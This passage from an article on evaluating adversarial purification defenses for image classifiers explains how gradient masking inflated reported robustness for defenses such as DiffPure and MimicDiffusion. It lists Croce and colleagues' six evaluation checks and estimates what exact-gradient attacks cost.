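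MimicDiffusion is the clearest parallel to the Langevin purifier. It starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to differentiate through it, and software normally omits these unless the programmer asks for them. MimicDiffusion's designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but *DiffBreak* restored the missing derivatives and measured 25.78% under a majority vote.

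Randomness can't explain the robustness of every purifier. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked deterministic purifiers that compress and reconstruct ImageNet photographs. With the 8/255 budget, one compression model kept 8.60% accuracy at its low-realism setting and 21.18% when it filled in realistic detail. They tried attacks that used exact gradients, treated the purifier as the identity when computing gradients, or used gradients from a separate network trained to imitate it, and concluded that gradient masking wasn't the cause. But their attacks used only 10 PGD steps by default, so longer ones might reduce the advantage.

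### Checks that would have caught the weak evaluations

In 2022, Croce and colleagues recommended six checks for defenses that do extra computation on each input:

1. Compute perturbations on the undefended classifier and on other models, then try them on the full defense. Include perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
2. Run black-box attacks, and check that the defense is more robust than the classifier alone.
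3. Attack the full defense with exact gradients wherever possible, using several losses and random starts.
4. If those gradients fail, try several approximations in the backward pass, including gradients from intermediate images.
5. Use EOT against randomness, or remove the randomness by fixing the seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and make sure it beats the attacks that ignore the defense.

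Unsuccessful perturbations matter in the first check because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails, so a transfer test on a robust classifier may consist mostly of clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test. When Croce and colleagues transferred high-loss perturbations instead, SODEF scored 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the classifier scored without it.

Different checks would have caught different mistakes.

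| Defense | Earlier robust accuracy | Later robust accuracy | Check that exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 49.28% | Exact gradients, or a proper transfer attack |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | Exact gradients |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 41.76% | Exact gradients, or a second approximation |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | A second approximation |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | 25.78% | Exact gradients that include the guidance |
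| 2021 Langevin purifier | 54.90% | 6.08% (smooth version) | An approximation that includes curvature |

The 2021 Langevin purifier's weakness would have been the hardest to detect. The purifier did well in a transfer test, its designers already used EOT, and its LeakyReLU activations would have made the third check falsely reassuring. Fixing the random seed would not have corrected the misleading gradient.

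The fourth check had the best chance of exposing the poor gradient, using a backward pass that smoothed the activations or estimated curvature from nearby images. A black-box attack with the noise fixed might also have exposed it, as one did on the noise-free version of ADP.

A test that needs less computation compares the change in loss predicted from the gradient with the actual change. The tester runs the purifier on an image, moves the image by one attack step, and runs the purifier again with the same noise. If the loss repeatedly changes by much less than predicted, the purifier is probably erasing changes that should have helped the attack. Curvature in the classifier's loss can also cause a mismatch, so the result suggests this problem but doesn't prove it. The test takes only two purifier runs per image, which makes it practical for a 1,500-step chain.

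A shared benchmark could enforce some of these checks, but purifiers have been hard to include. According to Croce and colleagues, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excluded randomized models in 2022, along with models that have zero gradients or optimize during inference. These exclusions made its standard attacks more reliable, but designers of randomized purifiers had to choose their own tests.

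### Evaluation in 2026

Some recent defenses are designed from the start to be tested with exact gradients. *NADD* (2026) uses a diffusion purifier with 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients during testing. Its main attack on CIFAR-10 uses 200 PGD steps with 20 draws per step. *NADD* also reports identity attacks, which allow comparison with older defenses.

*TARO* (2026) includes *DiffBreak*'s smooth-change attack in its tests. Two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy under it. *TARO* also runs a useful transfer test, applying perturbations computed against one of those purifiers to its own defense.

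Identity gradients are still common when purification requires a lot of computation. Kayhan and Yan used them in October 2026 to test their purifier for detecting fake speech, because backpropagating through the diffusion process took too much computation. Their attack used 20 PGD steps with 8 draws each on 240 recordings, and it left out one competing purifier for the same reason. They included the whole defense in the forward pass, even the component that decides whether to purify a recording. But the gradient still ignores how the diffusion model's output changes with its input, which made the image tests misleading. Hoang and colleagues also used identity gradients in February, for a purifier with fixed noise.

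### The cost of an exact test

Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack took 4.5 days for 510 images on the smooth EBM and 9 days on DiffPure. Larger images require much more computation. Liu and colleagues needed about a week on eight high-end consumer graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet photographs with 200 steps and 20 draws.

A test on only 50 images can still catch a large error. At 13 minutes per image, attacking them through the smooth EBM takes about 11 hours. The standard error of the measured accuracy is at most about 7 points, which is too large to rank two similar defenses but small enough to reveal a 44-point mistake. For diffusion purifiers, a tester can use the faster surrogate attack during development and exact gradients only for the final evaluation.

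The time it takes to test a defense shouldn't count as protection. A tester needs hundreds of images to estimate accuracy, but an attacker may need only one to succeed, and 13 minutes is a short time to spend on it.
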